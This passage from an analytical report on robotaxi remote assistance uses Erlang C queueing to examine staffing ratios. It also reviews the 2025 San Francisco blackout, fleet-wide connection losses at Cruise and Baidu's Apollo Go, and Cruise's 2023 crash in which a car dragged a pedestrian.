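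Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging how well the ADS performs. This is partly right, because a cautious car may request help it doesn't need. May Mobility similarly objects that companies' rates are not comparable. The number of requests is essential for staffing, however, and Waymo says in its letter that it tracks them by city and time of day to make sure it has enough agents.

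Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. These percentages alone don't show how much the total rate of requests changed. If other requests stayed at the same rate per mile, the total rate fell by almost 90%. If the total rate stayed the same, other requests became more than nine times as common. Motional attributes the change to improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, so the total rate probably fell.

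### How a queue forms

A pool of agents resembles a call centre, and managers of call centres have long used a formula called Erlang C to decide how many people they need. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. The calculation takes a few steps, shown here for an invented pool of ten agents:

1. **Arrival rate.** The cars send 600 requests an hour.
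2. **Handling time.** An agent takes 30 seconds over each request on average.
3. **Load.** Multiplying the two gives 18,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep five agents busy. This is the load, *A*. With *N* = 10 agents, each is busy 50% of the time.
4. **Chance of waiting.** Erlang C gives the probability that a new request finds all the agents busy.
5. **Mean wait.** Multiplying that probability by the handling time and dividing by *N* − *A*, the number of spare agents, gives the mean wait across all requests.

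The formula in the fourth step compares how likely different states of the pool are. The relative chances that 0, 1, 2 or 3 agents are busy are 1, *A*, *A*²/2 and *A*³/6, and so on up to *N* − 1 agents. The relative chance that all *N* are busy is *T* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*), where *N*! means *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1. The probability of waiting is *T* divided by the sum of *T* and all the other terms. With two agents and enough work to keep one busy, the two terms and *T* all equal 1, so one request in three has to wait even though the agents are idle half the time.

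The next table applies the formula to a pool of ten agents and a pool of 70, with 30-second requests throughout.

| Agents | Time each agent is busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Answered within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 0.2 seconds | 98% |
| 10 | 80% | 41% | 6 seconds | 66% |
| 10 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds | 39% |
| 70 | 80% | 5% | 0.1 seconds | 99% |
| 70 | 90% | 29% | 1.2 seconds | 86% |

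Waits grow much faster than workload. When ten agents go from 50% busy to 90% busy, they do 1.8 times as much work, but the mean wait becomes about a hundred times longer. This happens because requests arrive in random clusters, which a half-idle pool clears in seconds. A pool that is 90% busy has only one agent free on average, so the next cluster often arrives before the last one is cleared. If the load reaches 100%, the queue keeps growing until the load falls.

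A pool of ten agents that answered 98% of requests within 3 seconds would be busy about 50% of the time. A pool of 20, enough for 300 to 400 cars at Cruise's ratio, could be busy a little over 60% of the time and respond as quickly. If those 20 agents were busy 80% of the time, they would answer only about 83% of requests within 3 seconds. Cruise's response times suggest that its agents were less busy than the top of the 30–80% range, unless its pool was much larger.

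Agents in a large pool can also be busy more of the time than those in a small one without causing long waits, because a cluster of requests occupies a smaller share of them. Vogt relied on this when he wrote that Cruise deliberately overstaffed to handle local bursts of requests and expected to need fewer agents per car as the fleet grew. A larger fleet can therefore raise the ratio of cars to agents even if the cars haven't improved.

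The benefit depends on any agent being able to take any request. Waymo matches each request to an agent with the right certification, so its 70 agents may work as several smaller pools. If they worked as seven separate groups of ten, each 90% busy, the mean wait would be 20 seconds instead of the 1.2 seconds for a single pool. Having a second agent check difficult answers might have caught the error in Austin, but it takes up capacity. Ten agents who were 45% busy would be 90% busy if every request went to two of them.

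Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, which is untrue when a power cut or a road closure stops many cars at once. It also assumes that every request waits until an agent answers it, but Waymo's cars withdraw requests they no longer need, which would make real queues shorter than the formula predicts.

### Published staffing models

Researchers have used such formulas to estimate how many remote operators a whole country would need. In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) expected companies to share operators among vehicles, because having one for every car would save money only if operators earned less than drivers. He estimated, as summarised in his 2024 paper, that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, assuming one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving.

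In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) assumed that 10% of vehicles were driverless and that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, for ten minutes on average. In one of their two models, a car joins a queue when every agent is busy, and in the other, the system rejects its request. They estimated that New York would need 103 remote drivers at peak times and Phoenix 43. If requests came in strong bursts, the numbers rose to 122 and 54, increases of 18% and 26%. The smaller percentage increase in New York again shows the advantage of a large pool.

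Both estimates take their request rates from the disengagements that companies reported while testing in California. In a disengagement, the car stops driving itself and a person has to take over, while a remote assistance request may need only a confirmation. Cruise's cars opened a remote assistance session every four to five miles, over 2,000 times as often as Hampshire and colleagues assumed.

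Goodall calculates that about 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment. At his request rate and handling time, they would keep an average of about 2,500 operators busy. If they spent 2–4% of their time in remote assistance sessions, as Cruise's vehicles did, they would need 240,000 to 480,000. Disengagement rates may be a reasonable guide to how often a car gets stuck, but they are a poor basis for staffing a centre that also answers routine questions.

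Some designs would use several people per request. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a system in which a car that predicts trouble sends its situation to the centre shortly beforehand. Software there simulates several ways the scene could develop and assigns each to a different person, so the car receives a set of answers from which it can choose immediately. They calculate how many people the centre needs to keep the risk of exceeding its capacity below a chosen limit, and conclude that it would still be much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. Its staffing ratio would mean something different from Cruise's, since a single car could occupy ten people for a few seconds.

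The number of operators a fleet needs depends as much on the type of work as on the number of requests. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models operators who drive trucks remotely during a nine-hour shift. With one operator per truck, no truck waits, but many operators sit idle. With 0.3 operators per truck, or about one for every three trucks, waiting for an operator and handing over control delay the trucks. That ratio is too low for this kind of remote driving, but one agent for 43 vehicles may be ample for remote assistance.

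### A capable vehicle or a thin reserve

A high ratio of cars to agents could mean that the cars rarely need help, or that the company keeps few spare agents on duty for busy hours.

Most commentary treats Waymo's figures as a sign that its vehicles are capable. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* says the ratio of operators to taxis supports the company's claim that its software is in control for the vast majority of the time. A commentator quoted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* considers it hard evidence against the claim that the cars are remote-controlled, and contrasts it with the one operator per three vehicles that Chinese regulators long required. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* more cautiously calls the disclosure a clue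 to how often the cars need help.

If Waymo's figures are accurate, they rule out continuous remote driving, because seventy people cannot drive one or two thousand cars at once. If each agent helps one car at a time, then at the average speeds considered above, agents can help at most about 3–6% of the cars on the road at any moment. But Cruise's cars were in remote assistance sessions 2–4% of the time, so the ratio alone does not show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen is better evidence of improvement, although nobody outside the company can check it.

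Fleets with the same staffing ratio can have very different reserves of agents. Suppose two fleets each have 3,000 cars and 70 agents, a ratio of about 1 to 43, and both drive as many miles as Waymo's. In the first, a car sends a request every 50 miles and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it, so an average of four agents are busy. In the second, a car sends a request every 4.2 miles and an agent takes 40 seconds to answer it, so an average of 63 agents are busy.

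Passengers might not notice the difference on an ordinary day, since Erlang C gives a mean wait of only 1.7 seconds for the fleet with 63 busy agents. But if requests rose by 15%, that fleet would have enough work for 72 agents, and its queue would grow until the surge ended. The fleet with four busy agents could handle more than 15 times its usual number of requests. A short average wait is therefore weak evidence of a good reserve, especially in a large pool.

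A company can also have capable vehicles but only a small reserve of agent capacity. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and says its staffing will change accordingly. If requests per mile halve and the company assigns each agent twice as many cars, the ratio of cars to agents doubles but agents are as busy as before. If it assigns each agent three times as many, they are 50% busier, even though the cars drive better. A rising ratio therefore indicates a larger reserve only if cars per agent increase by a smaller factor than requests per mile fall.

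A few further numbers would separate these possibilities:

| Number | If the cars rarely need help | If the reserve is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of agent time per 1,000 miles | Low | Low or high |
| Share of time that agents are busy in the busiest hour | Well below 100% | Close to 100% |
| Slowest 1% of waits in that hour | A few seconds | Much longer, even if the mean is short |
| Occasions when the company kept cars off the road because agents were busy | Almost none | Regular |

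The first column of results describes a company whose cars need little help and which also has enough agents to provide it. The minutes of agent time measure how much help the cars get, and the other three rows measure how well the company can provide it. Each row should cover only agents who can answer ordinary requests, not event response staff who are dealing with a crash. Zoox already reduces the number of robotaxis available when its agents are too busy, so it could easily count the fourth number.

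A car that needs help but fails to request it takes up no agent time, so such failures would improve all four numbers. The company would therefore also have to publish what it finds when it reviews trips in which the car did not request help.

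## When many vehicles ask at once or lose their connection

Erlang C's assumption that requests are independent is roughly true on an ordinary day, because a delivery van blocking a lane in Phoenix has nothing to do with an odd traffic cone in Austin. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars in one city the same reason to request help within minutes. Engineers call this a common cause, a single event that disables or overloads several things at once when the designers had treated their failures as independent.

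### How a sensible request becomes a jam

In this example with invented numbers, 400 robotaxis are driving in a district where the traffic lights have gone out. Each car reaches a dark junction after an average of two minutes of driving. If it requests confirmation there, it waits for the answer. The company has 28 agents available for these cars, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, so they can give at most 56 answers a minute.

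The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Once the agents are busy all the time, the mean time to an answer settles at the number of cars divided by the answers per minute, minus the driving time between requests. If cars request help at every second junction, they drive for four minutes between requests, and the mean time is 400/56 − 4, or about 3.1 minutes.

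| Dark junctions at which a car requests help | Mean time to an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 seconds | 10 |
| 1 in 4 | Just over 30 seconds | 25 |
| 1 in 2 | 3.1 minutes | 176 |
| Every one | 5.1 minutes | 288 |

Doubling the rate from one junction in four to one in two multiplies the number of waiting cars by seven. The agents work as fast as before, and each car still follows the rule to stop, request confirmation and wait. This delays a single car by half a minute and may stop it from driving through a junction it has misread. When 176 cars wait at once, some will be in the way of an ambulance, so the blocked-road hazard from the roadworks analysis arises even though every car follows its rules.

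### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits in place until the agent replies.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi companies to carry passengers, asked what had gone wrong, and Waymo (2026) replied in a filing on 30 January. The city gave its account two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), drawing on emergency, fire and transit records. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit, adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief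 executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | Detects the first dark signals; its cars cross them without "notable issues" | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Starts returning cars to the depot because its own sites have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
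| 4 p.m. | Tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city | |
| About 5 p.m. | Receives far more confirmation requests than usual, and answers slow down | |
| 5:14–5:28 p.m. | | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo; staff call the hotline |
| 5:32–5:43 p.m. | | Crews go to a fire near Grant Avenue; the city sends companies two messages to avoid the area; a Waymo blocks a further unit |
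| 5:46 p.m. | | The mayor texts Mawakana about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:53 p.m. | | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Suspends its service | Staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | Parks its cars or sends them back to depots | Reports of incidents peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts the mayor that "all locations are clear" | |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled Waymo held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its staff had more urgent work than recording such incidents, so the true number was probably higher.

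Reports of stuck cars peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, perhaps partly because people report one only when it has been there for a while. Cars already on the road also still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or find somewhere to park. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a post published shortly after the blackout, Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves.

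### What the regulator counts as a stoppage

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of almost two per vehicle. According to Waymo's filing, the commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside help, such as an answer from a remote agent. The same car can be counted several times, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both present the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

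Waymo cautions that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, where a car may have been waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a crowded merge. The company also argues that confirming whether a car needed outside help would take an expert review of each stop. Both points are fair, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the long stops caused by slow answers. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every logged stop had happened at one of them, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a long stop, which supports the company's statement that the cars usually coped, although the city's streets still jammed.

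After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle continued "driving fully autonomously". That figure can include cars that needed remote help. A car that waits four minutes for an agent's confirmation and then crosses the junction is driving autonomously in Waymo's sense, because the ADS does the driving. Crews had to retrieve the cars after the other stops, and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that there were 62 such retrievals. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

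The definition also ignores how long a stop lasts beyond the first two minutes. A car that blocks a side street for 121 seconds counts the same as one that blocks an ambulance for half an hour, and a hundred cars that each wait 110 seconds don't count at all. From the published total, readers can calculate only that the cars stood still for at least 53 hours combined. The commission receives more detail, but Waymo claims that it is confidential, so the city can't compare where the cars stopped with the locations of its fire stations and ambulance routes.

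Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved one of its cars, while the city documented at least four in which they moved an automated vehicle. The difference might come from incomplete records on either side, and a shared log of each stop would settle it.

### Who knew what, and when

In terms of the control structure, the failure on 20 December appears to be that decisions had to be made in one place without information that was held in another. Each car could detect that the signal in front of it was dark, but not that the whole district had lost power. An agent saw one car's request at a time. Waymo's filing describes no alert at that time for a sudden rise in such requests, and presents one as an improvement made afterwards.

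Fleet managers were in the best position to act early because they could take cars off the road across the whole fleet, which neither a remote agent nor an individual car could do. Cars had been detecting dark traffic signals since noon, and by 3 p.m. Waymo's own buildings had lost power. The company began to recall cars then, but because of the trouble at its sites rather than the dark signals. It kept carrying passengers for almost three more hours, and during the last of those hours, responses to the cars' requests for help were already late.

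Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo says in its defence that its confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages and that the cars had little trouble in the first hours. Stopping a taxi service in a blackout also makes it harder for people to get home. A partial reduction at 3 p.m. would have affected fewer riders than a full suspension, and it would have left fewer cars on the road to get stuck at 5 p.m.

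The management failure is harder to separate from the software than Koopman's phrase suggests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment. With a small fleet, a handful of agents could handle every request the rule produced in an outage. As the fleet grew, the same rule produced many more requests at once, and someone had to check whether there were still enough agents. That check involves both the software team and the managers who set staffing levels.

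The city's emergency dispatchers knew exactly which cars were in the way, which was information Waymo needed. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., they called the company's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stranded cars were filling both of Waymo's queues by sending requests to agents and prompting calls from dispatchers. Meanwhile, the dispatch centre was taking about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

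The city reports an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text. A chief executive's phone is a poor channel for getting a particular car moved because it depends on two people being available. It didn't work well in the other direction either. In her 8:24 p.m. text, Mawakana apologised to the mayor because her staff had said they would tell him the cars were clear, and hadn't. A California law in force since July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds, which will be hardest to do during the events when first responders most need it.

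### What Waymo's two fixes change

Waymo has set up an internal alert to notify managers of sudden increases in requests about signals that are not working. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which the ADS in its cars receives as context. Managers and the ADS previously lacked this feedback.

The regional mark probably helps more, because it reduces the number of requests. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is out, and that glare or a passing truck makes the ADS miss a lit lamp at one signal in 2,000. When a signal looks dark, the chance that it is out is only about two in three, so a request for confirmation is reasonable. If the car knows that nine in ten signals in the district are out, that chance rises to over 99.99%, and the request has little purpose.

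The mark can also go out of date. If the power returns and nobody clears the mark, the true chance is back to two in three, but the car still acts as if it were near certainty. The car might then stop at a red light it cannot see and drive on when its turn seems to come. In STPA terms, the mark would be an action applied for too long. Waymo doesn't explain in its filing who sets and clears the mark, or how quickly.

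An alert on rising requests goes off only after requests have risen. It might have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, but a count of dark traffic signals would have given a warning hours earlier. Both fixes are specific to power cuts. According to the company's post, police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and a car that can't interpret an officer's gestures will still request help even if it correctly recognizes the blackout.

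Later events had other causes. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five stopped on flooded streets on 18 November. One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it into the right-hand lane. Waymo had watched the storm approach for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it paused the service only after 11 a.m. Five days later, with more storms forecast, it paused the service at 4 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing the service based on a forecast prevents a surge in requests for help, but few blackouts and no earthquakes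 are forecast.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company can increase the supply of remote assistance as demand rises. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many people it had added for surges. Extra agents help if they are working before the queue forms. In the invented district, at one request per two junctions, having 56 spare agents instead of 28 would cut the answer time from 3.1 minutes back to about half a minute.

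William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra confirmation. Whether that would have been safe depends on how often agents answered "no" at dark junctions, a figure Waymo has not published. If they almost never did, the confirmations caused the jams and prevented little, but if they refused one crossing in fifty, the confirmations may have prevented crashes.

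The city's emergency and fire departments want to be able to tell Waymo's software directly which areas to avoid. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. A direct link would keep more cars from approaching a fire within seconds, but it wouldn't move one that had already stopped in front of a fire engine.

### When the connection itself fails

During the December blackout, the agents answered late. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society speculates that the blackout could also have taken down the wireless networks, which would have prevented the agents from answering at all. The post notes that its author hadn't asked Waymo what backup networks it has.

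Cruise's cars stalled in groups when they lost contact with the company. SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets* (2022) cites a Wired report, based on internal documents, that Cruise lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May 2022 while the cars were stopped in the street. Over 90 minutes on 28 June, nearly 60 vehicles became disabled after losing contact with a server. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* counts at least four such losses since May 2022. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic*, an employee wrote anonymously to the state commission that they happened "with regularity".

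In August 2023, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped for about 15 minutes on Vallejo Street in San Francisco's North Beach district. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes the stoppage to a lost internet connection.

These incidents involve different points in the support loop. A second server would help with the 2022 failures but not with an overloaded mobile network, for which cars would need another carrier or a satellite link. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that robotics professor Missy Cummings told Reuters after the blackout that the federal government should ensure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A backup centre protects against the loss of the main one but does not help a car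 that cannot reach either.

On the evening of Tuesday, 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, in what may be the largest known failure of this kind. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's driverless fleet at more than 1,000, so either most cars were off the road at the time or the fault affected only some of them.

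The cause of the Wuhan outage is not settled. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports the police's preliminary finding of a system failure. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. A passenger also recalled a support agent blaming a network fault. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September, after the service had partly restarted, that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

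Passengers reported trouble getting help. One saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. That passenger reached an agent through the emergency button and got out. Another pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

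City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when a reporter called, a customer service representative knew nothing of a widespread malfunction and could only look into the matter with a vehicle number. This procedure works well when a single car breaks down. When cars fail across the fleet, each representative has accurate information about one vehicle but doesn't know about the wider failure, and each passenger gets a promise that the available crews cannot keep.

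### When a stop is not a minimal risk condition

An industry source quoted in FintecDaily defends the stops in Wuhan as a deliberate safety response and compares them with Waymo's in San Francisco. This defense is reasonable, because a stationary car with its hazard lights on is usually less dangerous than one that keeps driving with a fault it can't diagnose. The city's account of the San Francisco blackout lists delays but no crash into a stopped Waymo.

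In Wuhan, cars stopped on ring roads and elevated roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of some being hit from behind, although police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. One remained on an elevated road for nearly two hours until police came. A car stopped in a fast lane has not reached a minimal risk condition if its passenger must either stay there or walk across traffic.

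A stop that is acceptable at first can also become unacceptable. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several Waymos ran out of charge during the Fourth of July gridlock. A car with an empty battery can't use an agent's advice, however quickly it comes. A stop that harms nobody when one car makes it may also block a street if the next ten cars do the same. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, described lines of robotaxis in which the first doesn't know what to do and the rest "turn into paperweights".

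TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quotes analysts who suspect that the designers of the stopping mechanism did not plan for failures on this scale. Losing the connection doesn't by itself stop the ADS from driving, since steering and braking don't pass through the link. A car can therefore continue to a side street or a parking space, as Waymo says its cars are designed to do. A Chinese national standard, drafted in June and awaiting approval, would require the ADS to respond reasonably on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It would not settle what happens when hundreds of cars look for the same few parking spaces.

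Fleet managers can reduce that problem in advance by limiting how many cars are in one area. In the invented district, where cars request help at every second junction, 28 agents can keep the mean answer time to one minute for up to 280 cars, so managers would have to remove 120 of the 400. If cars request help at every junction, the limit falls to 168. With no connection, the agents cannot answer, and the limit depends entirely on how many cars can find a safe place to stop by themselves.

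San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size, and to make companies test them in exercises with the city. Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut off power, mobile networks and road access at the same time, so an earthquake exercise would have to include cars that have lost their connection and that crews cannot reach.

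## After a crash: who decides whether the vehicle moves

After a crash, a robotaxi can do harm by moving too soon, unlike during the San Francisco blackout, when robotaxis caused trouble by staying where they were. The ADS must decide whether to stay put or pull over when its sensors may be least useful, because whatever the vehicle hit can be too close for them to detect.

Staying put protects anyone who is under the car or touching it, and it preserves evidence for the police. Pulling over reduces the risk that another driver hits the stopped car, and it leaves room for an ambulance. As an example with invented figures, suppose a robotaxi has hit what could be a person, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone is underneath. On a city street, the chance that another vehicle hits the stopped car in the next minute might be 1 in 10,000. If both outcomes are equally harmful, moving at once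 is 500 times as risky as waiting a minute. In a fast lane, the chance of a second crash might be 1 in 100, and moving at once would still be five times as risky.

The answer changes if the robotaxi has only scraped the side of another car in that fast lane. The chance that someone is underneath might then be 1 in 100,000, and pulling over would be a thousand times safer than waiting. A good rule therefore depends on where the robotaxi is, what it hit and how much the ADS knows about the people nearby. A remote agent can supply some of that knowledge, but only if the robotaxi waits for it.

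### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The outcome of Cruise's worst crash depended on the decision whether to move the car after the impact. Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the crash with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's report, and neither firm set out to judge the company's safety practices as a whole.

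At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car named Panini and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side on a green light at Market Street. On the far side of the intersection, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed Panini's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times in seconds from when Panini hit her.

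| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in Panini's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the car |
| −0.25 | The ADS sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | Panini hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Panini stops |
| 1.83 | Panini starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
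| Within 5 | Remote agents connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers a mismatch between the wheels as a fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | Panini comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Cruise had programmed its robotaxi, Panini, to continue for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. Panini reached 7.7 mph as it pulled over, and it never recognised that a person was underneath. It stopped early because of a wheel fault, but took three seconds to halt because the fault triggered gradual slowing.

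Cruise wrote in its public summary that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent found that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But it also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented the contact. If the car had begun to slow when the Nissan hit her, it would have had two more seconds. Koopman adds that the car had accelerated while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

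### What the ADS had concluded

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The ADS detected the collision but misidentified where on the car it had happened. To locate an impact, it relied on what it had been tracking just beforehand. At that point the woman was so close that the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The ADS therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

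The ADS classified the collision as a side impact, so it responded by trying to stop in the outermost lane. This was a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. Panini was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS calculated that the vehicle had further to go. Panini started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

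By the time of impact, the ADS also no longer tracked the woman as a pedestrian. This did not affect what the car did next, because after a collision Cruise's software treated everything except a motor vehicle or other large object as a person. Panini therefore pulled away under a rule that allowed a car to keep driving after hitting a person with its side.

Several signals contradicted the ADS's process model. A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The ADS briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It also registered the slipping wheel but treated it as a problem with the car. Koopman argues that the software should have remembered a pedestrian it lost track of moments after another vehicle hit her a few feet away.

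### Could the remote agents have stopped it?

Cruise's remote agents were contractors in Arizona. According to Cruise's interview notes, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, one agent saw a pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could see and hear bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one agent declined an interview and the other did not respond.

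Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the quoted notes support a weaker claim. Between them, the agents had seen the collision and the car's movement, though neither is on record as saying at the time that the woman was under the moving car. The video reached them with a slight delay, and the clip the car sent automatically within seconds covered only the collision.

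The remote agents had very little time to act. If an agent connected five seconds after the impact and needed only two more to understand the scene and press a stop button, the command would have arrived about seven seconds after the impact. The car had begun to stop by itself more than a second earlier. A stop button would have been more useful if the wheel fault had not stopped the car first. At 7.7 mph, a 100-foot pull-over lasts about nine seconds, so a command at seven seconds could have spared the woman up to about 40 feet of dragging. It could not have prevented all of the dragging, because the car started moving before anyone had connected.

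The agents cannot have caused the movement either, because the software had chosen to pull over before any agent could have described the collision. But in notes for a meeting with NHTSA, a Cruise manager proposed to explain the pull-over as the designed response to what remote assistance had called a "minor collision".

A bystander's call alerted emergency dispatchers two minutes after the crash. Koopman finds no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the dispatchers, although the remote agents knew that the car had hit a pedestrian. Responders, who could see under the car, arrived about eight minutes after the crash. From then on they could influence whether it moved, and they used its communication link to ask the remote agents to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian.

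### Which explanation leads to the best remedy?

Investigators and critics have offered explanations at different levels of the control structure, and each points to a different repair.

| Explanation | Remedy | Where the remedy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS misjudged where it had hit the woman | Better sensing beside and beneath the car, and a memory of people who vanish from tracking | Some crashes will still hide people from the sensors |
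| The pull-over rule applied in a situation where moving was dangerous | Stay put after hitting anything that could be a person | The ADS may not recognise that it has hit a person, and a stationary car may block the road |
| Nobody with a correct picture could act in time | Keep the car still until an agent has checked that everyone is clear of it | The connection may be down, the agents busy or the cameras blocked |

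All three explanations are true of this crash, and any one of the remedies would have prevented the dragging if it had worked as intended. Exponent identifies the car's mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause, and the map error as a contributing factor. This fits its task of explaining the car's behaviour given Cruise's rules.

The rule is the stronger explanation. Even if the ADS had been right that the impact was on the side, it would have hit a person at 18.6 mph and driven off within two seconds. Someone who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed some impact and would not have continued without investigating. A driver who stops to investigate can be quite wrong about where the impact was and still not drag anyone. Changing the rule therefore protects against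 perception errors that engineers have not yet found.

Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured moving quickly because the company faced intense criticism for cars that got stranded in traffic. If so, a measure against one hazard from the roadworks analysis, a blocked road, made another more likely. He also argues that Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too early, since a person on board could have kept the car still without a data link.

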